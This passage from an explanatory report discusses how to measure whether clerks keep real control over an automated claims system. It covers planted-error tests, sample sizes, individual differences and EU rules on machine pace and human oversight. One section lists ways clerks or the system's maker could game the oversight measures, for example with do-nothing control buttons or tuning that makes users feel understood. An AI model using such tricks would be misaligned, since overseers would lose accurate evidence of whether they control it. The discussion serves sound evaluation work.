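| −0.4 to −0.1 | Acceptable, although there is a loss |
| −1.4 to −0.4 | There is a loss, but it could be on either side of the limit |
| −1.4 to −0.6 | The loss exceeds the limit |

The company can't yet use the automatic version if it has to show that the system is acceptable, but it can carry on if the clerks have to show that the system is unacceptable. Putting the burden of proof on the company is better where people can't refuse the system, because the company usually decides how large the test is. A small test gives a wide interval, which would help the company if the clerks had to prove harm.

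Forty clerks were too few. With the same spread of answers, a system that caused no loss would have had only about a 53% chance of passing, and the test would have needed about 73 clerks to raise that chance to 80%. If the true loss is 0.9, the company would need about 112 clerks for an 80% chance of showing that the loss exceeds the limit. It should run a new test with the number of clerks fixed in advance, because adding a few at a time and stopping when the interval looks right would make a wrong conclusion more likely.

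### Interpreting the pattern of results

The rating alone doesn't show why clerks feel less in control. The table gives likely interpretations of some combinations of results, with each result compared to the adjustable version.

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Good results, low control, rising lag | The system outpaces clerks, who keep up accuracy by working late or skipping breaks | Whether control recovers at a slower pace |
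| Good results, low control, no lag, fewer documents opened | Clerks keep up by dropping checks | How long they take when no claim is waiting |
| Good results, high control, missed planted errors | Clerks have disengaged, or have lost control without noticing | Whether the errors were visible, and whether clerks check more after hearing of a miss |
| Good results, low control, no lag, planted errors caught | Clerks supervise well but don't feel that the decisions are theirs | Whether they mind |
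| Control falls at first, then recovers; catch rate steady | Clerks were learning the system | Whether an update brings the problem back |
| Control recovers while the catch rate keeps falling | Clerks have got used to not checking | Whether they know how much they miss |
| Poor results, low control | The system works badly | Its ordinary faults, before anything else |

Suppose the 40 clerks had no lag with either version and accuracy stayed above 99%, but the share of claims whose documents they opened fell from 82% to 61% and the share of planted errors they caught fell from 85% to 64%. The clerks were probably keeping up by skipping checks. This makes the case against the automatic pace stronger than the rating did. It doesn't show whether the loss of felt control exceeds 0.5, but the company may have good reason to change the pace without knowing that.

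### When a loss of felt control is a harm

People often give up control gladly. Train passengers, for example, have no control over the train and rarely want any. Riedelbauch and colleagues cite research in which workers who expected robots to take over part of a task viewed them more positively. The guitarist who felt almost no agency in two AI concerts still found them rewarding. If evaluators treated every drop in a rating as harm, they would undermine people's agency by overruling their decisions about what to delegate.

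On the other hand, willingness can be weak evidence that all is well. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that people easily trade agency for convenience and that many use AI passively, without the reflection an informed choice requires. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, but the worry is reasonable. Employees may be unable to refuse a tool, and people can get used to a loss until they stop reporting it. People may also have to answer for what the machine does. For example, George and colleagues point out that drivers of partly automated cars remain legally responsible while doing less of the driving.

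Some of these objections are not about what using the system is like. It is unfair to blame a clerk for a decision that the clerk had no time to check, even if the clerk never minded the pace. The unfairness lies in how the company assigns responsibility, so the company should fix it whatever the ratings show.

A workable criterion for experience-level harm is that the system causes a loss of felt control that lasts beyond the learning period and that the person minds. Suppose one clerk's ratings of felt control are two points lower with the automatic version, but the clerk wants to keep it because the day goes faster. By this criterion, the system hasn't harmed that clerk, but it has harmed a colleague whose ratings fell by one point and who dreads every shift.

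"Minds it" is the weakest part of the criterion, since people may not know what they have lost. Evaluators can ask clerks in private whether they mind, then ask again after they have used the other version for a few weeks, when the contrast is fresh. They can also tell clerks how many planted errors they missed and see whether their answers change, or let each clerk choose which version to keep. This choice is more convincing than a rating because it has consequences, though some clerks might choose the automatic version only because it pays better.

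### Differences between people

A system can be acceptable on average and still outpace some of its users. Suppose 36 of the 40 clerks need 45 seconds per claim, and the four who use screen readers need 80. The average is 48.5 seconds, which is under the 60-second pace, but the system outpaces four people on every claim. Evaluators should report how many people can't keep up, as well as the average.

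Felt control also varies between clerks. If the differences in the worked example follow a bell curve, about 27% of clerks felt more in control with the automatic version, and about 23% rated their control more than two points lower. Some of this spread is noise in the ratings, and asking each clerk the same questions more than once would show how much.

Age, disability and skill can each change the effect of the same machine. An older clerk may need longer to read a screen but less time to recognise a suspicious claim. Someone with a tremor may gain control from assistance that a steadier person finds intrusive. Skilled people may lose more of their sense of agency, as in the music experiment, where trained students' agency ratings fell further than novices' when the AI wrote the whole piece.

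Many experiments can't detect such differences because of who takes part. George and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from a university community and excluded anyone who needed glasses and couldn't wear contact lenses, because of the virtual reality headset. They treat their results as preliminary evidence for the method, not as findings about drivers in general.

Including a few people from each group doesn't solve the problem. With four screen-reader users and the same spread of answers, the 95% interval for their average change would extend about 2.4 points either way. The company would have to recruit more of them, or examine each person's results and adjust the pace individually.

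### The burden of monitoring and ways to game it

Measurement takes time and can become a burden. The driving experiment took 90 minutes per person, including practice and questionnaires, for about 14 minutes of driving in the main trials. George and colleagues measured complicated ideas such as trust and responsibility with single questions so that people could answer them after every drive. A company could reduce the burden by measuring one week in four and asking no more than two questions per shift. Constant monitoring could also make clerks feel less in control, and the evaluator might wrongly blame the AI for this.

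Clerks will behave differently if their managers use the scores to judge them. They might open documents without reading them or warn each other about planted errors. A clerk who rejected every proposal would catch every planted error, so evaluators should also count how often clerks reject sound decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the law could similarly encourage providers to design systems that lead people to overcorrect. Clerks would be less tempted to game the scores if the evaluator were separate from management and managers couldn't see individual scores.

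The system's maker can game the measures too. In the driving experiment, people felt the car understood them better when there was less conflict at the wheel, even though the automation followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood. A maker could also raise ratings of control by adding a button that does little, or lengthen recorded reading times by disabling the "approve" button for ten seconds. Planted errors are harder to game like this, as long as the maker doesn't know what they are.

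### What laws and standards require

European Union rules on machine pace and human oversight address causes of these harms but don't require anyone to measure how people experience the harms.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), comes closest. It requires manufacturers to eliminate operators' discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them to the minimum possible. Manufacturers must take account of principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate", avoiding monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, and allowing for differences in operators' strength and stamina. Where relevant, machines that operate with varying autonomy must also communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand. The main provisions apply from 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026,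 *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*).

The ergonomics section sets no maximum pace and doesn't specify how to measure stress. A manufacturer could use ratings to show that stress is as low as possible, but the section doesn't require this. The regulation governs how manufacturers design machines, but an employer may decide how fast the line runs. It covers equipment with moving parts, so it applies to a sawmill's machinery but not to a chatbot or a coding agent.

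*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those used in education or criminal proceedings, be able to understand and monitor the system, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on its output). The article doesn't specify how much time they need, so a system with a stop button could still act before anyone could decide to press it.

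The article does require *effective* oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement means little unless someone checks whether measures meant to make people aware of automation bias work. But they say a violation would be hard to prove, because awareness is an inner state, one bad decision rarely demonstrates bias, and recreating the situation as an experiment would be expensive. Since no standardised test is available, they expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. A company that had run planted-error tests from the start would have much better evidence.

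In July 2026, the European Union postponed the oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For AI in machinery, the requirements will appear only in the Machinery Regulation, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety and standards. The European Commission has to add them in time to apply by 2 August 2028.

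Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. The draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, says it provides terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. If the final version specified how to test whether people can intervene in time, Article 14 would be much easier to apply.

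The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems and had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Good logs would provide lag and override rates but not ratings. ISO/TS 15066, which Riedelbauch and colleagues cite on worker safety, mainly concerns the physical protection of people working beside collaborative robots. ISO 10075-3 is more relevant because it sets requirements for methods of measuring mental workload, but it doesn't oblige companies to measure workload or felt control.
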